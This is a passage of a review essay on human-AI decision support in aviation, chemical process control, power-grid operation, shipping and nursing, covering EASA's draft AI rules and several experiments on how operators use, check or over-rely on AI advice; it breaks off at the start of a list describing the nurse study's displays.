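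The draft specifications of November 2025, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, cover Levels 1 and 2. EASA presents them as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which aviation law must take into account. According to 120magl's guide for the drone sector, *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, they exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning during use.

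The same guide describes a specification on human-centred design, DS.AI.170, that keeps several ideas from the concept paper: explanations for users, shared situation awareness, flexible task allocation and error management. The drafts would therefore begin to turn exploratory objectives into regulation. Consultation closed in February 2026.

Because these specifications are generic, EASA planned a second proposal to connect them to the existing rules for each part of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as moving towards such domain-specific requirements. A rule for conflict-resolution aids could specify how many seconds a controller needs to resolve a conflict, which a rule covering every aviation system cannot do.

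EASA (2026) announced that proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge). EASA accepted comments until 12 August. According to mefby's summary of the opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft keeps the distinction between cooperation and collaboration and the principle that users need the right information at the right level of detail and the right moment. The classification now has a Level 0, for AI that analyses information in the background without interacting with a user.

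The draft also covers large language models, but strictly limits how critical their tasks may be. Kirwan had assumed a year earlier that European law ruled them out for safety-critical systems.

For Level 3, the proposal introduces two forms of oversight. Under remote oversight, a person steps in only after the system raises an alert. Their response time therefore includes working out what has happened since they last paid attention, and if the system fails to detect its own problem, it will not alert anyone. Under delegated oversight, a separate system does the monitoring. According to mefby, EASA intends both forms to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act. But Article 14 is about oversight by people, so if no person supervises the second system, delegated oversight seems hard to reconcile with it, and there is no human performance to test.

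Another new idea, "net safety benefit", would let an applicant meet a less demanding assurance level if the AI makes operations safer overall, except where failure could be catastrophic. For an aid that works with a person, the benefit should depend on how well the two perform together. To show that controllers were safer with the aid, an applicant would almost certainly need to find out what they did when it was wrong.

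### Pilots object to any AI authority

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents European pilots, wants humans to remain the only decision-makers. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade press article on the draft specifications, it cautions against rules that could give AI operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical contexts while the technology is at its present level of maturity.

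The ECA and the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, developed their position, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, in December 2025. It holds that an AI should present a pilot with options and never a fixed outcome. The AI should show how it selected the options and how confident it is in each. The pilot chooses an option, or none, and starts any action that follows. Pilots must also be able to override any automation that depends on an AI.

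Their best argument is about liability. If an AI and a pilot share a decision, it may be unclear who is responsible, and the pilot might choose the action that is easiest to defend afterwards over the safest one. Keeping the decision with the pilot makes responsibility clearer, although the pilot may still have to justify it after an accident.

Read literally, the pilots' position would rule out Level 2, where an AI carries out actions automatically. It is also stricter than current practice with ordinary automation, since autopilots act without asking permission for each movement and TCAS gives one instruction that pilots must follow. ECA and IFALPA partly recognise this, since they also want an AI to have the same authority as a normal aircraft system, but this conflicts with their other demand wherever a normal system is allowed to act.

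EASA defends a graduated approach. It told Halldale that it classifies systems by their level of authority and sets stronger safety and oversight measures for the most critical uses. It would initially limit how critical an AI's task can be, and would not let safety-related systems keep learning in service. Low-risk applications could advance faster.

EASA's approach is better suited to cases where people are too slow, but the pilots are right that a veto does little good if nobody has time to use it. The agency should have to show, for each Level 2 task, how often representative pilots notice a wrong action and stop it in time. There may be time to gather that evidence. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035.

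### The HAIKU requirements and a cockpit assistant

The European research project HAIKU produced a more practical checklist for designers. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* groups 165 requirements into eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. Its scope is wider than EASA's because it also covers staff competence, well-being and organisational practices, which can affect whether people detect an AI's errors.

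Kirwan first worked out which kinds of AI were likely to reach cockpits and control towers. He then reviewed the history of human factors research and turned its lessons into requirements, written in language that designers could use. Three project teams then applied the requirements to their prototypes, two for the cockpit and one for the control tower.

The historical review leads to some demands that an on-screen explanation cannot meet. Crew resource management, which teaches pilots to communicate and make decisions as a team, would need to change if an AI began to share the crew's tasks. This training grew out of accidents in the 1970s, including the Tenerife disaster of 1977. Incident reporting systems would probably need new categories for errors in how people and AI work together. Crews would also have to practise in simulators with an AI that fails or becomes unavailable.

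FOCUS, one of the cockpit prototypes, guides a startled pilot's attention. It detects startle from signals such as breathing, heart rate and skin conductance. It then compares where the pilot is looking with where the pilot should be looking, based on the emergency procedure and the state of the aircraft. If the two differ, FOCUS highlights the relevant display, and once the pilot looks there, it moves on to the next item. It stops highlighting if the pilot is already looking in the right place. The pilot flies the aircraft throughout and can cancel the assistance.

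FOCUS gives a very compressed explanation, suited to a startled pilot. It directs the pilot to the evidence without describing its reasoning. In two sets of real-time simulations that exposed airline pilots to a lightning strike, it helped those who were startled to regain situation awareness and control quickly.

The sensors raise a problem for the organisation as much as for the designer. Kirwan notes that pilots may worry about recordings that could reflect on their medical fitness to fly. ECA and IFALPA want such data to be used voluntarily, and never for surveillance or punishment. If some pilots decline the sensors, FOCUS cannot detect their startle in the same way, so a performance requirement would have to cover flights without them.

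The other cockpit prototype, COMBI, helps a crew that can reach neither its destination nor its planned alternate. Finding another airport can take pilots 12 to 15 minutes, because they must consider fuel, the runway, ground handling and passengers' onward journeys. COMBI identifies up to three airports in less than a minute, and the crew can question its selection. The crew can use the time saved to check COMBI's suggestions, and a requirement could reserve some of that time for checking.

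The teams' experience suggested that the HAIKU requirements work at different design stages and levels of autonomy, and that designers find them acceptable. Kirwan had set out to learn whether the requirements would give project teams new insights and convincing improvements. That is a sensible first test for a checklist, but it only measures how the requirements affect designers. To measure how they affect pilots, testers could repeat the lightning strike scenario with FOCUS highlighting the wrong display, and record how many pilots look elsewhere before the aircraft has descended too far.

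## A simulated chemical plant: AI advice during alarm overload

In a simulated formaldehyde plant, an AI adviser helped people deal with simple faults faster. On the hardest fault, which set off many alarms at once, it made little measurable difference. In one analysis, people with prioritised alarms and paper procedures had the best chance of success. The adviser's recommendations were apparently sound, so the experiment shows that people can fail even with good advice when their workload is high.

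### Four kinds of support and three faults

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, divided 92 volunteers into four equal groups. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and their mean age was 25. The first group had paper procedures and an unranked list of alarms. The second had the same paper procedures and a list of alarms ranked by importance. The third had the ranked list and on-screen procedures. The fourth had everything the third had, plus the AI adviser.

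Each participant faced three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank fails, and the operator has to set the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply fails. The operator must switch to a backup that starts slowly, and reduce the power of a pump to keep the pressure from falling too far in the meantime.

The third fault begins with a temperature control in the reactor's heat recovery section. The operator has to call a supervisor, who sends someone to repair it on site. As alarms accumulate, the operator also has to keep the reactor from overheating until the eighteenth minute. Operators made every adjustment themselves and could ignore the AI adviser.

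The plant's logs recorded when participants acted, how close their settings were to those in the procedure, and what happened to the plant. After each fault, participants rated their workload on NASA-TLX and their situation awareness on another questionnaire. While participants worked, observers asked them questions such as which alarm to check first and what they expected to change next.

### How the adviser works

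Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, describe the adviser. Its main component is a dynamic influence diagram, a map of how the plant's variables affect one another over time, with probabilities attached to the links. The designers built it from the plant's physical equations. If the nitrogen control is on automatic but the flow is too low, the two facts conflict, and the program infers a fault. It then compares the operator's options by their expected utility:

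EU(a) = Σ P(h | e) · U(a, h)

Here a is an action, h is a possible state of the plant, e is the evidence from the instruments, and U is the value of the result. In an invented example, the evidence suggests a 30% chance that the nitrogen supply has failed. If it has, leaving the pump at full power causes a shutdown that costs $100,000, so the expected cost of full power is $30,000. Slowing the pump costs $10,000 in lost production whether or not the supply has failed. The program therefore recommends slowing the pump.

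The influence diagram recommends ranges, such as a nitrogen flow of between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning, supplies an exact figure. During training, it tried settings in the simulator and lost points whenever the plant deviated from its target. If its figure falls outside the recommended range, the operator sees only the range. The screen also shows the probable cause of the fault and a shortened procedure, and a box blinks when the advice changes.

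A hidden Markov model uses a sequence of recorded events to estimate something that nobody can observe directly. Here, it used plant records such as alarms and clicks to estimate whether an operator was heading for failure. The researchers fitted it to the logs after the experiment, so it did not affect the advice that participants received.

### Faster on simple faults, but not on the hardest

On the first two faults, people with the adviser acted sooner and restored the pressure faster than people with only the on-screen procedures (p < 0.001 for both measures). On the second fault, they also set the pump more accurately. On the third, the only significant difference Amazu and colleagues highlight is that people with the adviser acknowledged more alarms.

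The researchers used data from 87 participants to estimate each group's chance of success, once with a Bayesian network, which models how the variables depend on one another, and once with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome.

| Support | First fault (network) | Second fault (network) | Third fault (network) | Third fault (regression) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unranked alarms, paper procedures | 99% | 69% | 22% | 31% |
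| Ranked alarms, paper procedures | 99% | 87% | 52% | 38% |
| Ranked alarms, on-screen procedures | 99% | 86% | 36% | 43% |
| Ranked alarms, on-screen procedures, AI adviser | 98% | 91% | 31% | 45% |

On the hardest fault, paper procedures rank well ahead of the adviser in the network, while the adviser ranks first in the regression. The network result should probably carry more weight. The regression uses a single coefficient for the type of support, which treats the four groups as evenly spaced steps on a scale, so it cannot easily represent an aid that helps with one fault and hinders with another.

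But the network's estimates come from only 21 to 23 people per group. If they were simple success rates, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between paper and AI would run from 49 percentage points in favour of paper to 7 in favour of AI.

The researchers compared error rates only between neighbouring groups, so they never tested paper against AI directly. Ranking the alarms made a significant difference on the hardest fault (p = 0.034). Moving the procedures to a screen did not (p = 0.555), and neither did adding the adviser (p = 0.176). Even the first result is modest evidence, because the researchers ran 31 tests on that pair of groups, and chance alone would put one or two of them below 0.05. (The last p-value is also puzzling. Success rates of 36% and 31% in groups of 21 would give a p-value of at least 0.7, so the raw rates must have differed by more than the network suggests.)

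A requirement based on the third fault would be that a newly trained operator can keep the reactor's temperature below its highest alarm threshold for 18 minutes during an alarm flood. By the network's estimate, even the best group would have met this requirement only about half the time.

### Why good advice did not help more

Moving the procedures from paper to a screen may explain much of the difference between the paper and AI groups. The network's estimate falls by 16 points with that change, and by only another five when the adviser is added. No group used the adviser with paper procedures, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Amazu and colleagues suggest that paper is familiar and simple. Paper also leaves the screen free for alarms.

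Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, report observations from the two-hour sessions, half of each spent on training. Several participants did not immediately notice the adviser's suggestions. Others tried to follow the suggestions and the on-screen procedures at the same time, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the adviser. During the third fault, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, but none of them did. If people can't follow a simple spoken instruction during an alarm flood, they will probably also struggle to use advice shown in a blinking box.

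The advice for the third fault was also hard to carry out. In the simulator, the reinforcement learning program kept the reactor stable by changing the cooling temperature constantly and abruptly. A computer can make such changes, but a person who is also reading alarms will lag behind. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the program needs to account for human delay, as the designers of ACAS X did when they computed its instructions. The difficulty of carrying out the advice is probably the most important explanation, because clearer wording or a brighter box would not fix it.

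Abbas and colleagues treat the adviser's figures as close to ideal. On that basis, c (correct decisions when the aid is right) would be about 31% on the hardest fault, according to the network's estimate. The experiment provides no estimate of w (correct decisions when the aid is wrong), because nobody deliberately gave the participants bad advice.

Experienced operators might do better, since they would recognise more of the alarms and know the procedures. They might also use the adviser less. Abbas and colleagues looked closely at six people who had the adviser, and those who knew the industry better tended to prefer the procedures. Six people are too few to establish a pattern, and a nuclear regulator would want tests with crews like those who will run the plant.

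### Workload and situation awareness

Abbas and colleagues found that people with the adviser reported a lower workload on average than people with on-screen procedures alone, but the difference in the overall NASA-TLX score was not statistically significant. People with the adviser were less frustrated. During the alarm flood, their reported workload rose and their accuracy fell.

They also did worse on the situation awareness questions that observers asked during the task. This could mean that following the adviser left them with a poorer understanding of the plant. (The paper's conclusion states that situation awareness improved, which contradicts its own results.)

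However, the two groups were tested differently. Observers asked people with the adviser about its suggestions, and could ask the first question as early as the second minute, compared with about the sixth for many other participants. Some participants found the questions intrusive when they were short of time, so being questioned may have added to their workload.

### Asking a chatbot or reading a dashboard

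*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss of advantage on harder tasks. In the study, 134 industrial managers worked on three tasks based on factory data. About half used a dashboard of charts and filters, and the others queried a chatbot that could retrieve the same data.

| Task | Accuracy with chatbot | Accuracy with dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% |
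| Middle | 87% | 83% |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% |

The dashboard's lead on the hardest task is too small to be reliable, but the chatbot's advantage shrank significantly between the easiest task and the hardest. The chatbot reduced reported workload on every task, but the reduction on the hardest task was less than half that on the easiest. It also saved time on the less demanding tasks. Managers were still no more willing to base a decision on the chatbot alone than on the dashboard alone.

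Figliè and colleagues attribute the pattern to how each interface presents information. A chatbot saves people from searching for a figure, but its answers arrive one at a time. To compare several figures, people have to remember earlier answers or scroll back to them, while a dashboard can show them all at once.

The explanation is plausible, but everyone did the hardest task last, so tiredness and practice could also have affected the results. The chatbot used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a newer one might do better. The data also didn't change while the managers worked, whereas in a control room the plant would keep changing while the operator typed a question. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the two, which would let operators ask for a particular figure while still seeing the rest.

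### Support that adapts to workload

If the best support depends on workload, a system could measure workload, perhaps from the operator's body, and change what it shows. Abbas and colleagues used a watch to record pulse, skin conductance and temperature, and special glasses to record eye movements and pupil size. People with the adviser had a slower pulse, which suggests less stress, but higher skin conductance, which suggests more. A system might therefore classify the same person as relaxed or overloaded depending on which signal it used. Amazu and colleagues add that eye trackers are acceptable only in tests and simulators.

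A plant already records what operators do, and Amazu and colleagues used those records to predict failure. The number of alarms was the best predictor, followed by which of the three faults the person faced. The time to a person's first action did not help predict failure, so people could meet a requirement for a quick first response and still go on to fail. When the researchers added questionnaire responses, high workload and poor situation awareness also predicted failure.

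The network classified 89.5% of attempts correctly, whereas always predicting success would have been right 72% of the time. However, the network used totals that are complete only when a scenario ends, such as the number of alarms, so its accuracy does not show how early a system could intervene. A high alarm count may also reflect the state of the plant more than it reflects the person.

The hidden Markov model updates every second, so it is better suited to giving warnings. Abbas and colleagues report that it predicted failure on the hardest fault with 95.8% accuracy, sometimes well in advance. They left a real-time trial for later work.

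False warnings would be a bigger problem in a real plant, where failures are rarer. The network caught 78% of failures and wrongly flagged about 6% of successes. If operators failed in 10 of every 1,000 incidents, it would flag about 8 failures and 58 successes. Nearly nine in ten display changes would then affect operators who were coping.

Once a system predicts failure, it could warn the operator or a supervisor, check the operator's actions, or offer to make the adjustments itself. Abbas and colleagues would require the operator's confirmation before automation took over. Confirmation preserves the operator's authority but gives an overloaded person another message to read. For a fault like the third one, automation still seems more promising than further advice, because the computer can make rapid adjustments that a person cannot.

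The system could also shorten the displayed procedure while an operator is halfway through it. The operator would then have to find their place again and might miss a step that is no longer shown. Even without such a change, some participants in the plant experiment skipped crucial steps while using the adviser.

Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose estimating workload without body sensors for submarine crew members who review cybersecurity alerts alongside other duties. Signs of high workload would include tracking more than 15 nearby vessels or other contacts, or making three manoeuvres within an hour. The system would then hold back minor alerts and show only the most important step in an AI's reasoning about a serious alert. But the estimate applies to the whole room, so it would be the same for a rested operator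 and an exhausted one.

Hiding alerts is risky because an attack can do the most damage when the crew is busy. Conklin and colleagues would therefore estimate exposure to attack separately and show more alerts when outside connections are open. They would also keep every hidden alert for audit and make operators regularly review a sample. They have not tested the design, and they only hypothesize a link between the submarine's situation and the quality of human review.

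Amazu and colleagues recommend a simpler approach for control rooms, which is to hide the adviser's suggestions until the operator asks for them. Some participants already worked this way, turning to the adviser only when they had no time to follow the full procedure. Operators would judge their own workload, so the system wouldn't need a sensor that could misread it. But an overloaded operator may not think to ask, and hiding everything would remove the early warnings that probably explain much of the adviser's success on simple faults. A compromise would be to announce the fault immediately and hide only the recommended remedy.

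## Pilots and power-grid operators: options instead of one recommendation

A decision aid can recommend one action, or it can help operators compare several and choose for themselves. In a flight simulator, pilots who received recommendations diverted to an unsuitable airport more often than pilots without AI. Dutch power-grid operators use a tool that offers several plans for the next day and lets them choose. They find it easy to use, but its evaluation did not measure whether they make better decisions with it.

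### Reasoning forwards or backwards

People who start from the facts, rather than reasoning backwards from a recommendation, may think of something the aid has left out. Cognitive forcing encourages people to start from the facts but gives them no help while they form their own judgement. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) propose that an aid should instead help with whatever makes the decision hard. Pilots choosing an airport need help gathering information from scattered sources, while doctors who suspect sepsis may need help deciding which laboratory test to order next.

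A related idea is evaluative AI, which Miller proposed in 2023. The aid presents evidence for and against several options, and the person weighs it. For Adam Hart's patient, such an aid might have listed low blood pressure as a reason to give fluids and the dialysis catheter as a reason to withhold them.

### Thirty-two pilots and three diversions

Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches with 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. Each pilot flew three simulated flights alone, with a tablet that showed nearby airports on a map and in a table of runways, weather, fuel and flying time. Eight pilots used each of four versions:

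- the map and table alone, once the emergency had begun
- recommendations of up to three airports, ranked for the type of emergency
- continuous hints, which marked possible problems such as a wet runway in yellow or red, from normal flight onwards
- hints during normal flight, followed by recommendations in the emergency

The pilots had to choose an airport and had full authority to ignore the aid. The recommendations came from a hand-tuned scoring formula rather than machine learning, but the formula used so many criteria that pilots could not easily tell why an airport scored well.

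On the first flight, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva. The aid favoured Paris Charles de Gaulle, a sound choice, and 30 of the 32 pilots went there. On the second flight, a passenger had a suspected heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The aid favoured Casablanca, and 31 pilots chose it. Those 31 included seven of the eight pilots without AI, so the recommendation probably made little difference.

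The third flight tested what pilots did when the aid was wrong. A power cut had closed Hamburg, and the aid favoured Hanover, the usual alternative. Other flights bound for Hamburg were also diverting to Hanover, which was running out of room, but the aid did not account for traffic. Pilots who asked about traffic learned of the problem.

| Version | Average time saved on first flight, compared with no AI | Chose Hanover on third flight | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
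|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 85 s | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 99 s | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 119 s | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Pilots with recommendations chose Hanover significantly more often than pilots without AI (p = 0.02). However, two of the pilots without AI avoided Hanover only because Berlin was closer. If the test counts only pilots who thought of the traffic, the comparison is five against two, which could easily be chance (p = 0.16 on the same kind of test).

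The evidence for preferring hints to recommendations is even weaker. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), a later paper on the same experiment, reports that hints led to less over-reliance than recommendations, but this finding comes from comparing four pilots with six. The hints also misled some pilots by marking Berlin's slightly wet runways in red. Several found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe. A red mark can therefore act as a recommendation to go elsewhere.

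Recommendations did not produce faster decisions than hints, because pilots had to spend time checking them. In the medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with recommendations alone, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.073). Many had already chosen Casablanca in case of an emergency, and the recommendation confirmed their plan. Timing started only when a pilot called up the aid or switched it to emergency mode, so the result leaves out the effort of preparing. That effort is worthwhile if it comes during a quiet part of the flight, but a workload requirement should still include it.

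Preparation helped less on the other two flights. Securing the failed engine took several minutes, and by then the aircraft was well away from where the pilot had assessed the options. Before the Hamburg closure, pilots had mostly prepared for an urgent landing, but they needed a convenient airport near their destination.

### Letting pilots change the advice

Pilots who received recommendations could edit the criteria behind them, for example by relaxing a limit they thought too strict. Some did this when the aid left out their preferred airport, and felt reassured once it appeared in the list. This is a useful way to adapt advice, but the reassurance is partly circular because the airport appeared only after the pilot changed the criteria. One pilot, who could not get the preferred airport onto the list, had a better reason to reconsider the choice and did so.

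Seventeen pilots wanted to know exactly what the figures covered, such as whether the fuel remaining on arrival included the final reserve. Far fewer asked how the scoring worked. Their questions suggest that a short list of what the aid left out, starting with traffic, might have prevented more mistakes than an explanation of its scoring formula.

Pilots also suggested hiding recommendations until they had made their own choice. One compared this to a captain who keeps quiet so that the first officer can offer an independent view.

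The study has clear limits. Airliners normally have two pilots, who might catch each other's oversights. Each group had only eight people, 30 of the 32 participants were first officers, and the aid was clearly wrong on only one flight.

### What has followed in the cockpit

Later projects have developed the idea of comparing airports but have not repeated that experiment. In *DLR Project NICo* (2025), González Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues gave seven two-pilot crews an app that ranked airports by distance, fuel, crosswind and spare runway length. The four criteria counted equally unless the pilots changed the weights. After a flap fault in a full-motion Airbus A320 simulator, the pilots reported an average workload of 7.4 out of 100. The researchers conclude that the app lowers workload, but no crew flew the same scenario without it.

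A prototype from the same project comes closer to evaluative AI. *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype* (Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz) describes a view that compares each airport with one the pilot selects, using green bars where it is better and red bars where it is worse. Fourteen pilots rated the prototype favourably overall in video calls, but they could not operate it themselves and the faults they faced were not urgent.

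Ternus (2024) tested an advisory system with 18 pilots in an A320 simulator. *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance* (Ternus, 2026) compared two versions of that system's interface, one of which revealed more about how the system worked. The more transparent version did not necessarily increase trust, but it helped pilots judge whether their trust was appropriate. That is more useful than a general rise in trust, but it doesn't show how often pilots would reject a bad airport suggestion.

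The German Aerospace Centre (DLR) is developing Hawkeye. *Enabling faster and safer decision-making in the cockpit* describes it as continuously displaying the three best airports, which pilots can compare on up to 15 factors. This resembles the combined version in the 2024 study, but pilots in that study saw no recommendations until the emergency. If Hawkeye shows a ranking throughout the flight, pilots may never form their own plan for it to confirm.

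### How GridOptions finds different plans

GridOptions is a decision aid in the control room of TenneT, the company that runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. It helps operators prevent congestion, which occurs when a power line carries more than its safe limit, or would if another part of the grid failed. Operators can often reduce the load on a line at little cost by changing how lines connect inside substations, which reroutes the electricity. Otherwise, they may have to pay power stations to change their output.

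The grid has too many possible layouts to check by hand. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes how the tool's first version searched for next-day plans across nine substations. It used a fast approximation to estimate the load on every line for each permitted layout and period of the day, then repeated the calculation with individual parts of the grid out of service. It discarded layouts that would overload a line and favoured those that could stay in place for a long time.

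A plan is a sequence of layouts, one for each period. The program gives each plan a cost:

cost = Σ wᵢ · cᵢ

The terms cᵢ measure the load in normal operation, the load after a failure, how often the layout changes, how much switching each change needs, and how many substations are split into separate parts. The weights wᵢ express how much each of these matters. The program draws many random sets of weights and finds the few best plans for each set. A plan that is best when switching has a high weight may be poor when spare capacity matters most.

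The program then groups plans by the substations they alter and picks several from each group, because an operator might otherwise receive 20 small variations on one idea. This search for plans that are both good and different is called quality-diversity optimisation, and it typically leaves 20 to 30 plans for a day. A slower, more accurate model checks them before they reach the operator.

Even this was too much to give people every evening, because operators must understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it, and the calculations could take too long. The first deployment therefore used a fixed shortlist of plans, which the program tested against each new day's forecast. The team would update the list about once a month, after going through the new plans with the operators. This was a sensible compromise, but on an unusual day the best plan may not be on the list.

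*Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) seeks better search methods using four objectives first identified for GridOptions, but does not compare its results with those of GridOptions. Better search may not help much while operators' attention limits how many new plans they can use.

### Three options and two objectives

Suppose a grid operator is choosing between three plans for tomorrow afternoon. The figures are invented. "Load" means the highest load on any line after the worst single failure, as a percentage of that line's limit.

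| Plan | Highest load | Switching actions | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep the usual layout | 98% | 0 | Nothing to switch | Almost no room for forecast error |
| B: change one substation | 90% | 2 | Moderate margin, little work | Less margin than C |
| C: change three substations | 84% | 6 | Largest margin | More work and more chances for a mistake |

Let p be the number of percentage points of load that the operator would accept to avoid one switching action. The plans then score 98 for A, 90 + 2p for B and 84 + 6p for C, where lower is better. C is best if p is below 1.5, B if p is between 1.5 and 4, and A if p is above 4. An aid that recommended only one plan would have to set p for the operator. With p set at 2, it would recommend B.

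The operator may know something that changes the choice. If the forecast tends to underestimate solar power on clear days, the load might be 10% higher than predicted. If it rises in proportion under all three plans, it would reach about 108%, 99% and 92%, which makes C more attractive. But if a maintenance crew is working at one of the three substations, C may be impossible.

A fourth plan, with a load of 89% and four switching actions, shows why the program keeps several plans for each set of weights. No other plan beats it on both objectives, yet it doesn't rank first at any value of p. An operator who could make only four switching actions might still prefer it to B.

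### Comparing, rejecting and changing a plan

The GridOptions dashboard shows the usual layout first, with the highest load in each hour and warnings in yellow and red. Operators can add other plans to the table, sort and filter them, and open the detailed loads or a drawing of the switches. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) classifies the dashboard as evaluative AI because it offers evidence for and against a range of options. The evidence is mostly figures, so operators have to build the arguments themselves.

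Operators make and carry out every decision, and they can reject all the plans. Changing a plan is harder because the dashboard displays results calculated beforehand. If an operator wants to make only four of the six switches in plan C, somebody has to calculate the loads again, because a partly completed plan could overload a different line. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest letting operators enter their own plans and compare them with the tool's, which would make the dashboard much better at supporting adaptation.

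A benchmarking report by NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found that similar grid tools were not integrated with grid companies' main control systems and that their user interfaces were underdeveloped for control rooms.

### Easy to use, but not shown to improve decisions

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. The operators did 11 small tasks in the control room. Four completed everything without help, two asked a question near the end, and two needed help more often. Nobody failed a task.

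In broader exercises that followed, three operators rated the tool's usability at 92 out of 100 and their workload at zero. The researchers had chosen two of them for doing especially well on the first tasks. The workload rating also suggests that the exercises were much easier than a difficult evening. These operators sometimes skipped the switch drawings because they knew which actions a plan needed. Skipping them saves time with a fixed shortlist, but could become risky if a familiar plan changed slightly.

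The evaluation did not include poor advice from the AI, measure the quality of decisions, or compare operators' performance with and without the tool. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues report that simple plans often reduce the load on congested lines by 10–20%, and that the tool's plans are better than the ones operators often consider. These results do not show whether operators choose the better plans.

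*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) offers a better model for a test. In the study, 35 medical providers each worked through 12 simulated emergencies: three without AI, three with information from an AI, and six with both information and recommendations. Some recommendations were deliberately wrong, so the system was 75% accurate. Participants knew it could make mistakes, but not how often.

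TenneT could use the same design, with a hidden flaw in every plan on some days, such as a switch that is out of service. AI reliability would then be the share of days on which the list contains a safe plan. Testers would count how often operators choose a safe plan when the list has one, and how often they notice that it has none and find their own. Because there are only eight users, each would need to work through many days.

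### When there is no time to compare

GridOptions suits the evening before because operators can wait about an hour for an answer. Closer to real time, they need to know when comparing must stop. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, define the last time to decide as:

last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect

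Suppose an overload alarm sounds at 14:00 and the line will disconnect automatically at 14:20. If switching takes eight minutes, the operator must decide by 14:12. If each unfamiliar plan takes three minutes to examine, the operator can examine four. Examining 25 plans would take 75 minutes, and an operator with only two minutes to decide could not properly examine even one.

Lack of time may become a bigger problem for TenneT's operators. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis based partly on observations in TenneT's control room, reports that operators increasingly have to react to congestion as it happens. They have less time to find the best solution and sometimes settle for a worse one.

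People in a hurry can also treat the first item in a list as the recommendation. In the medical emergency, many pilots looked only at the first airport in the table, even when the aid had only sorted the airports by flying time. Designers should therefore test the first entry as if it were a recommendation. When people have only seconds to act, as with a collision warning, one clear instruction is better. For emergencies that allow minutes to respond, grid operators could compare plans in advance and agree which to use if a particular power line fails, provided they check that conditions have not changed.

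### Ship officers and the final decision

Both aids leave the final decision to a person, and mariners may want the same. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) starts from the premise that ship operators may welcome help but be reluctant to delegate final authority in situations such as collision avoidance. Its survey did not measure this directly.

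The survey had 66 complete responses, about half of them from captains or officers of the watch, who are in charge of navigation during their shift. Respondents looked at pictures of a simple encounter between ships and a crowded one, first without an AI assistant's advice and then with it. They generally disagreed that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral about statements expressing trust in it. They trusted it about equally in the simple and crowded encounters.

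Most respondents said the assistant had not changed what they intended to do. This is weak evidence of independence, because the assistant was always right and most respondents had already read the situation correctly, so they had little reason to change their minds. In their comments, some worried that junior officers would stop learning to judge traffic for themselves. Others thought an assistant would give young officers confidence, or more time to consider things the assistant did not know.

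A survey can record whether officers say they would override an assistant, but researchers would need a simulator to find out whether they do.

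## Nurses and an early-warning system: testing people with good and bad predictions

In an experiment at Ohio State University, correct AI predictions helped nursing students and nurses tell which patients were heading for an emergency. The most misleading predictions left them almost unable to tell, or made them worry more about the wrong patients. On a real ward, a nurse who spots a wrong prediction also needs the authority to act on that judgment, but many American nurses report that they cannot change an AI-generated score.

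Hospitals have long used simple scores to detect patients who are getting worse. In *AI Comes for Nursing*, Wells and Park (2026) contrast these scores, which assign points by fixed rules set by experts, with AI systems that learn patterns from data and estimate probabilities. A 1,050-bed hospital in western Romania has used such an AI system since September 2024. The system continuously scores adult inpatients and sends ranked alerts to the nursing station, but does not prescribe treatment (*Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System*).

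### Ten patients and four displays

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods published the Ohio State experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the task, which was to monitor patients remotely and judge who would need urgent care. Each participant reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care. The screen always showed the patient's demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI then added one of the following:

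- nothing
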